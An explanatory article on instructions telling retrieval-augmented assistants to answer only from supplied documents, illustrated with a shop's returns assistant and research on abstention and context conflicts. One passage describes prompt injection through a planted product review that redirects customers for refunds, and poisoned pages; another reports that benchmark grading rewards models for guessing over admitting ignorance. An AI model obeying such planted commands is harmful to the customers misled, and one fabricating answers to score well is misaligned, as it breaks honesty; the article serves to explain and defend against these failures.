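# Instructions to answer only from supplied documents: what they do and do not guard against

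## How retrieval-augmented systems work and what the instruction says

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of having a large language model answer questions from a chosen set of documents. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, which is called its prompt. In a RAG system, other software searches the documents for passages relevant to a user's question and adds them to the prompt with the question. OpenAI's developer guide *Prompt engineering* gives two common reasons for doing this. The added text can supply facts that were not in the model's training data, such as those in a company's private files, and it can restrict the response to sources the developer has chosen.

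The second of those aims depends on the model keeping to the passages, and nothing in the system forces it to. Developers therefore often add a faithfulness instruction, a sentence or two telling the model to answer only from the passages, to say that it does not know when the passages lack the answer, or both.

### From documents to an answer

Before any user asks a question, software splits the documents into passages, often a few paragraphs long, and builds an index of them. A keyword index records which words occur in which passage. Many systems also compute an embedding for each passage, which is a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a search for "send back" can find a passage about "returns". Aalto University's *Reference Text and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a page from a course for beginners, lists keyword search, embedding search and a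 mixture of both as the usual choices.

Splitting the documents into short passages makes the search more precise, but it can separate a rule from its exceptions. Longer passages keep more of the surrounding text but include irrelevant material, which takes up room in the prompt. If a shop's returns page covers unopened goods in one paragraph and opened goods in the next, splitting the page between them leaves a passage that looks complete but covers only one case.

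When a question arrives, a component called the retriever compares it with the indexed passages, ranks them by how closely they match it, and keeps the top few. A passage can match the question closely without answering it.

The system then combines the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the retrieved passages and the user's question. OpenAI's *Citation formatting* suggests wrapping each passage in a tag with its own identifier, such as "block1", so that the model can cite the passage that supports a claim. The model receives the combined text as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and writes its answer one token at a time. OpenAI's interface labels messages by author, and its models are supposed to give the developer's messages priority over the user's. But OpenAI says a typical developer message starts with the assistant's role and rules and has the added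 context near the end, which puts the retrieved passages in the same message as the rules.

When it answers a question, the model can draw on the context, which is the set of documents or passages placed in the prompt, and on its internal knowledge, which is what it learned in training. Google's *Prompt design strategies* illustrates the difference with a question about a Google Wifi router whose light is slowly blinking yellow. With no context, the model produced a generic list that began with restarting the router and the modem. Google then added the router's table of light signals to the prompt, with an instruction to respond only with the text provided, and the model returned the matching entry, which is to check the Ethernet cable.

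Three more terms describe the answer. An answer is faithful if the context supports it and factual if it is true of the world, and it can be either one without the other. A fabrication is a specific claim that the model presents as an answer although the context does not support it. The everyday word "hallucination" does not distinguish unfaithful answers from false ones. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, for example, applies it both to text that is factually wrong and to text that is inconsistent with the given context.

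### A shop's assistant and its instruction

Suppose that an online shop puts an assistant on its website. A customer has opened a box of headphones and asks whether the shop will still take them back. The retriever finds one passage:

> Customers may return unopened goods within 30 days.

There is nothing in it about opened goods. The shop's system prompt contains a typical faithfulness instruction:

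> Answer using only the passages provided. If the passages do not contain the answer, reply "I don't know" and refer the customer to our staff.

The first sentence, the restriction clause, limits the model to the context. The second, the abstention clause, gives it something to write when the context does not contain enough information to answer. In that case, a model that follows both clauses tells the customer that it does not know.

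Aalto University demonstrates this behaviour with an invented creation myth about a being named Arton Kahvikuppi. The prompt supplies the myth, asks for the capital of Finland, and tells the model to write "Insufficient information" if the text does not contain enough information to answer. The model writes that phrase, although the answer, Helsinki, is well within its internal knowledge. This case is easy because the myth has nothing to do with Finland. The shop's case is harder because the passage and the customer's question are both about returns.

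Developers can use either clause without the other, and the effects differ. With the restriction clause alone, the shop has told the model where to look but not what to write if the answer isn't there. With only one sentence to answer from, the model may well reply that the shop does not take back opened goods. Many customers would read the passage the same way. The reply uses only the supplied words, but it is still a fabrication, because the passage does not state it and the shop may have a separate rule for opened goods, such as store credit.

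With the abstention clause alone, the model can decline to answer, but it isn't told to avoid using its internal knowledge. Its training text will have included the returns policies of many other shops, so it may tell the customer that opened goods can be returned within 14 days because that rule is common elsewhere.

The condition in the abstention clause also matters. "If the passages do not contain the answer" makes abstention depend on the supplied text. With "If you don't know the answer," a model that has a plausible answer from training may not treat the condition as met.

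### Where the practice came from

The idea that a system should decline to answer when a text lacks the answer is older than RAG. It comes from reading-comprehension tests, in which a program receives a paragraph and a question about it. In the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) of 2016, every question had its answer in the paragraph, so a program could score well by choosing the phrase that looked most likely. In 2018 Pranav Rajpurkar, Robin Jia and Percy Liang released SQuAD 2.0, which added more than 50,000 questions whose answers were not in the paragraph. Crowdworkers wrote these questions to resemble the answerable ones, and a program now had to recognise them and decline to answer them to score well.

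Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term retrieval-augmented generation in 2020, for a model that combined what it had learned in training with an external store of text it could search. Researchers trained both this system and the early SQuAD 2.0 programs on examples of the task, rather than giving them a written instruction. The SQuAD 2.0 examples included unanswerable questions, with abstention marked as the right response. Developers could replace that training with a sentence in the prompt only once models became good at following plain-language directions. Writing a sentence takes far less work, but the earlier programs had learned the behaviour from thousands of examples of the same task.

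The sentence spread through software libraries. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building applications on language models, both appeared in late 2022 and supply default prompts, so developers don't have to write their own. The defaults differ in which clause they include. LangChain's *system_template*, which belongs to a routine that puts all the passages into one prompt, instructs the model to use the context and then adds: "If you don't know the answer, just say that you don't know". This abstention clause refers to the model's knowledge instead of the passages, and the prompt has no restriction clause. LangChain's *DEFAULT_TEXT_QA_PROMPT_TMPL*, from another routine in the same package, requires an answer from "the context information and not prior knowledge" but offers no way to decline. A developer who switches between the two routines therefore swaps one safeguard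 for the other, possibly without noticing.

The default question template in LlamaIndex's *Chat Prompts Customization* has nearly the same wording as LangChain's second prompt, with a restriction clause but no abstention clause. A default system message in LlamaIndex's *Completion Prompts Customization* repeats the restriction and adds a rule that the model should never directly refer to the context in its answer. This rule makes replies smoother, but it also removes phrases such as "according to the returns page", which would help a customer see where a claim came from.

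### What the AI laboratories recommend

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has recommended an abstention clause since at least April 2024, when its *Minimizing hallucinations* described permission to say "I don't know" as "giving Claude an out". The company's guidance as of November 2026 still lists that permission first among its basic techniques. Anthropic writes, without giving a figure, that it can "drastically reduce false information". The restriction clause comes last in a separate list of advanced techniques. Between the two are methods that require more work from the model, such as copying exact quotations from a long document before starting the task, or finding a supporting quotation for each claim and withdrawing any claim that has none.

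OpenAI's advice has changed with its models. *Using GPT-4.1*, written for a 2025 model, offers an instruction with both clauses. The model must use only the supplied documents, and if it does not know the answer "based on this context", it must reply with a fixed sentence, even if the user insists on an answer. The guide also offers a looser version, in which the model relies on the context by default but may add some of its own knowledge when the question needs it and the model is confident. The looser version would be a poor choice for the shop, because basic knowledge helps to explain what a warranty is but cannot settle what this shop does with opened headphones.

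By 2026 the company had become more cautious about strict wording. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to keep words such as "always", "never" and "only" for rules that have no exceptions, and to write decision rules for matters of judgement. For answers based on documents, it asks them to define which claims need support, how much evidence is enough and what the model should do when evidence is missing, such as abstain. It also recommends that the model search again if the first results do not answer the core question. In the shop's case, a second search might find the missing paragraph on opened goods. The guide also warns that absence of evidence "shouldn't automatically become a factual 'no'", a mistake a shop assistant could make if it had only a restriction clause.

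OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to the company's newest models as of December 2026, covers writing style, finishing tasks, code and interface design, but has no advice on grounding answers in documents or on abstaining. This omission is weak evidence that the instruction has become unnecessary, since the guide covers only behaviours that OpenAI chose to address. Some of its sample prompts for long tasks tell the model to make reasonable assumptions, state them and carry on. This suits a coding agent, but the same line in the shop's system prompt would work against the abstention clause.

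Google's advice is the most detailed but not entirely consistent. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide*, as of January 2026, warns that a blanket order such as "do not infer" can stop the model from doing basic logic or arithmetic, or from combining facts in different parts of a document. Answering a customer who bought unopened headphones 12 days ago requires such a step, because the model must work out that 12 is less than 30. The guide recommends telling the model to calculate and deduce from the provided text without using outside information. But its sample instruction for developers whose context contradicts real-world facts forbids the model to "assume or infer" from the provided facts. The sample includes strong versions of both clauses, limiting the model to facts directly mentioned in the context and requiring it to state that the information is not available if the exact answer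 is not written there.

Under the same sample, the model must treat anything the context does not mention as "completely untruthful". Taken literally, this could lead a model to conclude that the shop does not allow returns of opened goods because the passage does not mention them, even though the passage leaves the matter open. But under the sample's final sentence, the model should state that the information is not available. It is hard to tell from the text alone which of the two instructions a model would follow.

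The companies also differ on where the instruction should go. For GPT-4.1 with a long context, OpenAI found that instructions worked best when placed both before and after the documents, and that instructions given only once worked better before them. For Gemini 3, Google Cloud advises putting prohibitions at the end, because the model may drop them if they come too early in a complex request. Each company is describing its own models, so both may be right. A business that changes supplier should expect to test its instruction again, even if the wording stays the same.

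### Where the shop's assistant can fail

The passage may not contain the answer, as in the case of the customer with the opened headphones. Both clauses are meant for this situation, but the model may still supply a rule that isn't in the passage.

The passage may also be false. The shop may have cut its returns period to 14 days last month and left the old page in the index, or an attacker may have planted a page with invented terms (a poisoned document). An assistant that follows the instruction exactly will then tell a customer with unopened goods that they have 30 days, or repeat the invented terms. Aalto University points out that asking a model to answer from specific documents guarantees neither that it will comply nor that the documents are accurate.

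A retrieved passage may also contain a command. If the shop's index includes product reviews, someone can write a review that tells the assistant to send every customer to another website for refunds, and the retriever may deliver it along with the returns policy. If the model follows the command, the attack, called prompt injection, has succeeded. The shop's instruction to answer only from the supplied text doesn't exclude the review, because the review is part of that text.

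## The difference between a supported answer and a true one

A faithfulness instruction requires the model to give answers that the context supports, but not to check whether the context is true. Whoever chose the documents is still responsible for their accuracy. In the shop's case, that means the staff who maintain the returns page and the index.

Suppose that the shop accepts unopened goods for 30 days, as its passage states, and gives store credit for opened goods, which the passage does not mention. There are then four possible kinds of answer about the headphones:

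| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | "You can return unopened headphones within 30 days." | The same sentence, after the shop has cut the period to 14 days and left the old passage in the index |
| Unsupported | "You can return opened headphones for store credit." | "You can return opened headphones within 14 days for a refund." |

The supported answer becomes false when the shop shortens the period, even though the passage, the instruction and the model have not changed. The model cannot detect this from the prompt.

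The answer about store credit is correct and useful to the customer, but it breaks the restriction clause. If the rule came from the model's training text, this is leakage, a correct answer given from internal knowledge when the context does not contain it. If the model guessed, the answer was correct by luck. The same behaviour can produce the false promise of a refund, and a customer cannot tell from the wording which reply to trust.

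### A test for support

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turned support into a test that human raters can apply. A passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s". The researchers deliberately left factuality out of the test. They treat the passage as a reference and recommend measuring source quality separately.

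Raters must apply the test to what a reply means in the conversation rather than to its words alone. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". Raters have to check the full claim that Harrison was 25 when that album came out. Similarly, if the customer with the opened box asks about a return and the assistant replies "Yes, within 30 days", the reply is a promise to take back opened headphones. The passage does not support that promise, even though the reply looks like a quotation from it.

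### When the context is sufficient

The test for support works only once the model has written an answer. It is also useful to know beforehand whether the passages could support an answer at all. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context C as sufficient for a question Q if and only if some answer A′ exists that is plausible for Q given the information in C.

"Plausible" means that A′ could be an answer to the question, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a location. This is a rather weak test on its own, since "no" is a plausible reply to the customer with the opened headphones. The researchers' informal version is stricter and requires the context to contain all the information necessary for a definitive answer. The context is insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or if it lacks specialised knowledge that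 the question requires. The shop's passage is insufficient for opened goods because it is compatible with a refusal, a refund or store credit.

The definition can be applied without knowing the correct answer, which Joren and colleagues wanted because a working system has no correct answer to check against when a customer asks a question. It also allows the context to contain a wrong answer, so the passage about unopened goods remains sufficient after the shop has changed its policy.

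Relevance is a weaker condition. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about the web's "Page Not Found" error. The question states that the error code, 404, takes its name from a room that held a database of error messages, and asks which famous laboratory the room was in. One passage places Room 404 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and is sufficient. Another explains that a 404 error means the server cannot find the page, perhaps because of a typing mistake or because the page has moved. It is closely related to the question and useless for answering it. (The story of the room is a legend, which Robert Cailliau, who helped to develop the web at CERN, has called a myth. The sufficient passage supports a false answer.)

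A near miss is a context that is on the topic of the question but doesn't contain the answer. The shop's passage is a near miss for the customer with the opened headphones.

### What "only from the context" permits

Some answers follow from the context without appearing in it word for word. The restriction clause forbids them if read literally, but a sensible reading allows at least some.

A customer bought headphones on 20 November, has not opened them, and asks for the last day to return them. The date 20 December is not in the passage, so a very literal reader would repeat the 30-day rule or decline to answer. It is more sensible to add the 30 days, and researchers who test models generally accept this kind of inference. Rashkin and colleagues count Harrison's age as supported by a passage that gives only the date of birth and the month of the album's release. In *RefusalBench*, a test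 of whether models decline to answer at the right times, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tell the models to use only the context, but add that common-sense inference and basic mathematics are "permitted and expected".

Adding the 30 days is safe, but the starting date may be wrong, because the shop's passage does not state whether the period runs from purchase or from delivery. A careful reply would tell the customer that the last day is 20 December if the period starts at purchase, and that the passage does not specify when it starts. If the customer asks whether there is still time, the model also needs today's date, which the developer has to supply.

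A model sometimes needs common knowledge to connect the passage to the question. Suppose the passage also says that audio equipment must be returned by courier, and the customer asks how to return unopened headphones. Nothing in the passage classes headphones as audio equipment, so a model that took the restriction literally could not answer. Google Cloud's strict sample instruction would have this effect, since it forbids the model to use its own "common sense". A sensible reading lets the model treat headphones as audio equipment, because nobody who understands the words would dispute that they are.

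It is harder to say how much knowledge of this kind a model may add. Rashkin and colleagues list a borderline case in which a passage gives the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the answer gives 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, which not everyone does, and assume that all the figures refer to the cinema versions. Joren and colleagues more firmly reject connections that merely seem likely. If the context states only that Bob's mother was born in New York, it is not sufficient to conclude that Bob was too. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born there.

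A workable rule is to ask whether the shop could have decided the matter differently. The model can supply the fact that headphones are audio equipment, because the shop has no say in that. But the shop does decide what happens to opened goods, so if the documents don't cover them, the model should not fill the gap with a general impression of how shops behave.

Two passages may contradict each other, with one giving 30 days for unopened goods and the other giving 14. Read literally, the restriction clause permits either answer, because a passage supports each. The abstention clause doesn't clearly apply, since the passages contain two answers. Under the definition of Joren and colleagues, contradictory context is insufficient, so the model should not simply pick one.

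How a model should handle conflicting passages depends on why they conflict. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, collected 458 questions with web search results and had expert annotators classify any conflict among the results. In 161 cases there was none. In 115 the sources gave different but compatible answers, which a model should combine. Another 115 involved conflicting opinions or research findings, which it should summarise neutrally. In 62 some sources were out of date, and it should prefer the recent ones. Only 5 involved misinformation, which it should disregard. These proportions reflect the researchers' choice of questions and don't show how often each type of conflict occurs in ordinary searches.

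If the shop's passages carry dates, the assistant should use the newer one. If the 14 days apply only to sale items, the passages don't conflict, and the assistant should explain both rules. Without dates or other clues, it should tell the customer that the shop's pages contradict each other and refer the question to staff. Disregarding misinformation is more awkward under a restriction clause, because to recognise which passage is false, the model may have to use the internal knowledge it has been instructed to leave aside.

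A developer can add a rule for contradictions, but it may make other answers less accurate. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) tested such a rule in *FaithEval*, a benchmark of faithfulness to context, by telling models to reply "conflict" if the documents disagreed. When the researchers kept this instruction for ordinary contexts with no conflict, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

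A question may contain a false presupposition. Suppose a customer writes: "I have 60 days to return unopened headphones. Do they start when the parcel arrives?" The passage does not state when the period starts, so a model that follows the abstention clause literally answers "I don't know", and the customer still believes they have 60 days. A sensible reply corrects the figure to 30, which the passage supports, and says that the start date is not given.

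The model cannot tell whether a question's presupposition is true if the passage doesn't address it. If a customer asks why the shop charges a fee for returns, an assistant with only the 30-day passage can reply that it finds no mention of a fee, but it cannot say that there is none.

### Six reasons not to answer

The shop's abstention clause has one condition, that the passages do not contain the answer. Muhamed and colleagues distinguish six defects in a question or its context that can prevent a reliable answer, and missing information is only one of them. They start with questions that models can answer from the context and have language models, including some of those under test, alter the question or the passage so that it has one of these defects. Applied to the shop, with extra passages where necessary, the six look like this:

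| Defect | Example at the shop | A useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The customer asks about returning "the case", and the passages give different rules for phone cases and suitcases | Asks which one the customer means |
| Contradiction | Two undated passages give 30 days and 14 days for the same goods | Reports the disagreement and refers the customer to staff |
| Missing information | The customer asks about opened goods, and the passage covers only unopened ones | States that the passage does not cover opened goods |
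| False premise | The customer asks why returns cost money, and a passage states that they are free | Corrects the mistake |
| Wrong level of detail | The customer asks how long refunds take on average, and the passages describe two past refunds | Gives the two times and explains that they do not establish an average |
| Request for opinion | The customer asks whether 30 days is fair | Gives the period and leaves the judgement to the customer |

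The defect in the refunds row is easy to confuse with missing information. Muhamed and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the context has no relevant facts or has them at the wrong scale. Their example of the wrong scale is a question about the average salary at a company with fifty employees when the context gives only two of the salaries. If several defects seem to apply, the model must choose the most specific one, with missing information as the last choice. But the models they tested tended to use missing information as a catch-all.

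If the assistant says only "I don't know", neither the customer nor the shop can tell how to fix the problem. If the question was ambiguous, the customer can rephrase it. If the shop's pages contradict each other, the shop has to remove the old one, and if the information is missing, it has to write a new page.

*RefusalBench* includes mild versions of each defect, and a competent model should answer despite them. For the more serious versions, the model must reply only with a code naming the defect. This makes replies easy to score but rules out most of the useful replies in the table. It also means researchers can disagree about the same behaviour. If two passages with different dates contradict each other, a model that chooses the newer one does what Cattan and colleagues recommend, but the instructions in *RefusalBench* could be read as requiring it to decline. Developers therefore have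 to specify which behaviour they want.

### When the context contradicts known facts

People disagree most sharply about faithfulness when the context is plainly false. Ming and colleagues built one part of *FaithEval* from multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. For each of about 1,000 questions, they had a language model write several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong answer, such as that wood is magnetic. Their prompt to the tested models included the instruction to reply "using only the information provided in the context". They counted the answer supported by the invented evidence as right and the true answer as wrong.

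Without any context, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly. With the false context, it gave the context's answer to only 47.5% of them. People scored 95% on a sample of the same test, so the passages were clear enough. These results are from 2024, but Google Cloud warns that the newer Gemini 3 may also fall back on its training data if the context contradicts real-world facts, for example by stating that crabs have never existed.

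Rewarding a model for claiming that wood is magnetic when the context says so may seem perverse, but faithfulness is hard to observe otherwise. When the context and the model's memory agree, a correct answer could come from either, so the test uses a false context to make them differ. Documents should also override memory in many ordinary situations. The model may have learned that online shops usually allow 14 days for returns, or it may have learned this shop's own policy from an old copy of the website, but the customer needs the 30 days in the current passage. A model that sets aside the context about wood because it seems wrong might do the same to an unusual returns policy. Ming and colleagues add that in fields such as healthcare, finance and law, answers without support in the documents can damage trust and have severe consequences.

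The case against is that people who ask questions generally want true answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, propose a rival standard, which they call situated faithfulness. A model should answer correctly whether or not the context is correct, by weighing its confidence in the document against its confidence in what it already knows. They measure this as the average of two accuracies:

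SF = (accuracy with true contexts + accuracy with false contexts) / 2

The first accuracy can reach 100%, but the second cannot exceed the model's accuracy without context, because a false document does not help the model with questions it could not already answer. A model that knows 60% of the answers can therefore score at most 80%, the average of 100% and 60%.

This ceiling also shows that the two standards conflict only where the model has knowledge of its own to set against the document, as it does with wood and magnets. The model has no independent knowledge of a private rule that the shop wrote last week, so its accuracy with false contexts is zero whatever it does. The best it can do is follow the document every time, which is also what *FaithEval* rewards. Developers also cannot count on one improvement to raise both kinds of accuracy. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Factuality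 Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* that improving a model's factuality can make it less faithful to context.

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions comparing medical treatments, each with reports of clinical trials, and replaced the real treatment throughout with an invented word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illegal substance such as mustard gas or heroin. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly answered as though the trials were genuine. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, each model's average rate of "uncertain" answers was less than 13 percentage points higher than its rate for the real treatments.

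Mo and colleagues conclude that models arguably put too much weight on faithfulness, though they accept that it is usually desirable and that the right boundary is unclear. Their questions leave some room for a kinder interpretation, because a typical one begins "Given these studies", and a model that reports what the studies found has answered it. The more serious failure is that the models added no warning, since a reply can report the trial results and also point out that heroin at a toxic dose is not a treatment.

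The shop can use part of this solution. "According to our returns page, you have 30 days" is a true statement about the page even if the page is out of date, and it lets the customer know where to check. But a customer who relies on it still has 16 fewer days than they expected.

The right standard for the shop depends on the subject of the question. The shop sets its own returns policy, so its documents should override the model's memory on that subject. But the shop can't decide whether a product is electrically safe. If a product page wrongly describes a mains charger as safe to use in the bath, a customer is much better off with an assistant that objects. The shop's restriction clause treats the returns policy and the product page the same way.

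## How an instruction changes what the model writes

A faithfulness instruction changes how likely each possible answer is. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, describe the reply as a draw from a probability distribution:

p(answer | instruction, context, question)

The instruction is an input to the model, like the passage and the question, and it changes how likely each answer is. It can make a fabrication very unlikely but not impossible.

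### One token at a time

The model doesn't choose among complete answers. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. With I for the instruction, C for the context, q for the question and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

p(answer | I, C, q) = p(y₁ | I, C, q) × p(y₂ | I, C, q, y₁) × p(y₃ | I, C, q, y₁, y₂) × …

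Each token therefore depends on the ones before it. If the reply about the opened headphones begins with "Yes", the most likely continuation is something like "you can return them within 30 days", and "I don't know" becomes very unlikely.

The figures below are invented, but they show the kind of change the shop is hoping for.

| Reply about the opened headphones | No instruction | Both clauses |
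|---|---|---|
| "We don't take back opened goods." | 45% | 12% |
| "You can return them within 30 days." | 30% | 6% |
| "You can return them within 14 days." | 15% | 2% |
| "I don't know. Please ask our staff." | 10% | 80% |

The restriction clause makes the 14-day reply less likely and replies that reuse the passage's words more likely. The abstention clause then moves most of the probability to "I don't know".

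If the software picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, about 20 in 100 customers with this question still get a fabrication. Developers can often make the software take the likeliest token every time. All 100 customers then get the same reply. Here it would probably be the right one, but if the likeliest tokens formed a fabrication, all 100 would get that. Neither method checks the finished reply against the passage, so the developer would have to add a separate check. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and they may use it to look for a rule on opened goods. But the model produces its reasoning in the same way as its answer, so it can miss that the rule is absent, or notice and still find a reason to give an unsupported answer.

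### How models learn to follow instructions

A base model is a model that has only learned to continue text. It might continue the shop's prompt with a second customer's question, because a document that starts like that could well contain more questions.

Further training, often called instruction tuning, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give it prompts paired with good responses and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make those responses more probable. They usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses, people or software score them, and developers adjust the parameters to favour the high-scoring ones. If the training includes questions about passages that lack the answer, with "I don't know" as the good response, the model becomes more likely to abstain on similar prompts. This tendency may be weaker for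 prompts unlike the training examples.

Yeh and Li's results show how strong the tendency can be. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma3-27B, Google's open model, on trivia questions that the model could answer without a document. When they added a document on an unrelated subject, the base version still answered 89.4% of the questions correctly and declined 3.8%. The tuned version answered 1.7% correctly and declined 97.6%. This would suit the shop, which doesn't want answers from memory, but it would annoy someone who wanted help with a quiz. The comparison varied the documents and not the instruction, so it doesn't show how much an abstention clause adds.

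But tuning makes some models rely less on the document. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models a false statement followed by a question about the same fact, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" On average, tuning made the Qwen3 models 12.7 percentage points less likely to give the memorised answer, but it made the "Instruct" versions of Ministral-3 20.9 points more likely to give it. These prompts contained no instruction about which source to use. After switching models, a company may therefore find that the same instruction has to overcome a stronger tendency to answer from memory.

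### When the passage and the model's memory disagree

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *How faithful are RAG models?*, measured whether models follow a supplied document or their internal knowledge when the two conflict. They collected 1,294 questions on drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer, and altered the answer in the document. They first asked GPT-4 each question without a document and recorded its answer, along with the average probability of the answer's tokens as a measure of confidence. Then they asked again with the altered document and noted which answer it gave. The final version of the study, known as ClashEval, covers six models.

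They also tried three wordings of the instruction on GPT-4:

- The strict prompt told the model that it "MUST absolutely strictly adhere" to the context and must not rely on previous knowledge.
- The standard prompt, based on those in LangChain and LlamaIndex, was "Use the following pieces of retrieved context to answer the question."
- The loose prompt asked the model to consider the context but to use "reasonable judgment based on what you know about" the subject.

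GPT-4 gave the document's answer more often with the strict prompt than with the standard one, at every level of confidence. With the loose prompt, it gave the document's answer much less often when it was confident, and the rate fell more steeply as confidence rose. The three prompts differ in what the model may draw on but not in whether it may decline to answer, so the comparison tests only the restriction clause.

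In all six subjects, the more confident GPT-4 was in its own answer, the less it used the document. Wu and colleagues fitted a straight line to this relationship for each subject, and the slopes ranged from -0.1 for news to -0.45 for dates. Suppose that the model's confidence is 0.2 on one question about a date and 0.8 on another:

change in use of the document = -0.45 × (0.8 - 0.2) = -0.27

On the second question, where the model is more confident, it would be expected to give the document's answer 27 percentage points less often. For news questions, the same rise in confidence would lower that rate by only 6 points. Wu and colleagues report that the effect persisted under the strict prompt.

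The size of the alteration also affected whether GPT-4 used the document's figure. Without a document, GPT-4 gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation. It answered 30 mg when the unaltered document listed that dose, and 45 mg when an altered document listed that instead. When the altered figure was 3, 12 or 300 mg, it still answered 20 mg. A model might similarly replace a misprinted returns period of 3,000 days with a more ordinary one, which might be sensible but would break the restriction clause.

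The six models in ClashEval differed widely. When the model's own answer was right and the document's was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. The higher rate would suit a developer who wants answers faithful to the document, but not one who wants true answers. Both models date from 2024, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) ran a similar test on newer models. Each question came with a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. Jeripity Venkata gave the model no instruction in one version of the prompt, told it to answer "Based ONLY on the following document" in another, and told it in a third to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows the share of replies that repeated the false answer.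 The version without an instruction used 450 questions and the other two used 100.

| Model | No instruction | Only the document | Own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 100% | 70.8% |

Four of the five models took the document's answer at least 96% of the time without being told to, so the restriction clause could change little. The opposite instruction had a far larger effect, especially on the three commercial models. A recent model may therefore need no restriction clause to use a passage that contains a plausible answer. The clause can change more when the passage lacks the answer, as with the opened headphones, but Jeripity Venkata's documents always contained one.

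The questions also made it easy to follow the document, because many were about obscure films and books. Even GPT-5.5, the best of the five, answered only 62% correctly without help. Confidence mattered again when Jeripity Venkata had the models answer first and then showed them the false sentence. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer for 94.6% of the most obscure subjects but only 71.0% of the best known. So if the shop's assistant has already told a customer that the returns period is 14 days, a passage retrieved later in the conversation may have less influence than it would have had at the start.

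In another study, a recent model followed the restriction clause less reliably. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) selected questions that each model consistently answered the same way, then supplied passages that agreed or disagreed with that answer. They told the model to ignore its own beliefs and rely solely on the passage. GPT-5.2's accuracy, judged against the passage, was about 31 percentage points lower when the passage contradicted the model's answer with an implausible claim than when it agreed. One such claim was that a dance party caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars.

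How plausible the changes were probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Jeripity Venkata usually replaced one film director with another, which is more like changing 30 mg to 45 mg than changing it to 300 mg. The studies also differed in document length and question format, which may have contributed.

The wording of the question can matter as much as the instruction. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the question about a capital with an unfinished sentence, such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the share of memorised answers changed by 80 percentage points or more in the most sensitive models. The largest of these models had 32 billion parameters, and the prompts had no system message, so a commercial assistant may be less affected by wording. Still, the shop can't control how customers word their questions.

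Larger open models also tend to rely more on memory. Fouilhé and colleagues found this for all six kinds of fact they tested. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, measured how much retrieved documents changed the probability of a "yes" answer to contested questions. On a curve fitted to ten open models, the average change fell from about 18 percentage points for a model with 1 billion parameters to about 12 for one with 70 billion. Size explained less than half of the variation. Neither study included an instruction to answer only from the documents, which might have offset the larger models' reliance on memory.

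### Why models answer when they should decline

The conflict tests supply a passage that contains an answer. When the passage doesn't contain one, a model may still give an answer when it should abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to how researchers and developers grade models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average if it guesses than if it abstains.

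Suppose a test contains 300 questions like the one about opened headphones, each from a different shop. Each shop refuses opened goods, refunds them or gives store credit, but the passages don't include its policy. If the three policies are equally common, a model that guesses at random can expect about 100 points, and a model that always abstains gets none. The guessing model ranks higher, although it would have misinformed about 200 customers.

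Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the test's instructions and deducting t/(1 - t) points for each wrong answer. An abstention still scores zero. For a model whose answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is:

expected score = p - (1 - p) × t/(1 - t)

The expected score is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A guess among the three policies then has an expected score of 1/3 - (2/3 × 3), or about -1.67, so the model now does better by abstaining.

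"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but its grading scale might still rank an abstention below a reasonable reply that contains a fabrication. Even with retrieval, this kind of grading rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

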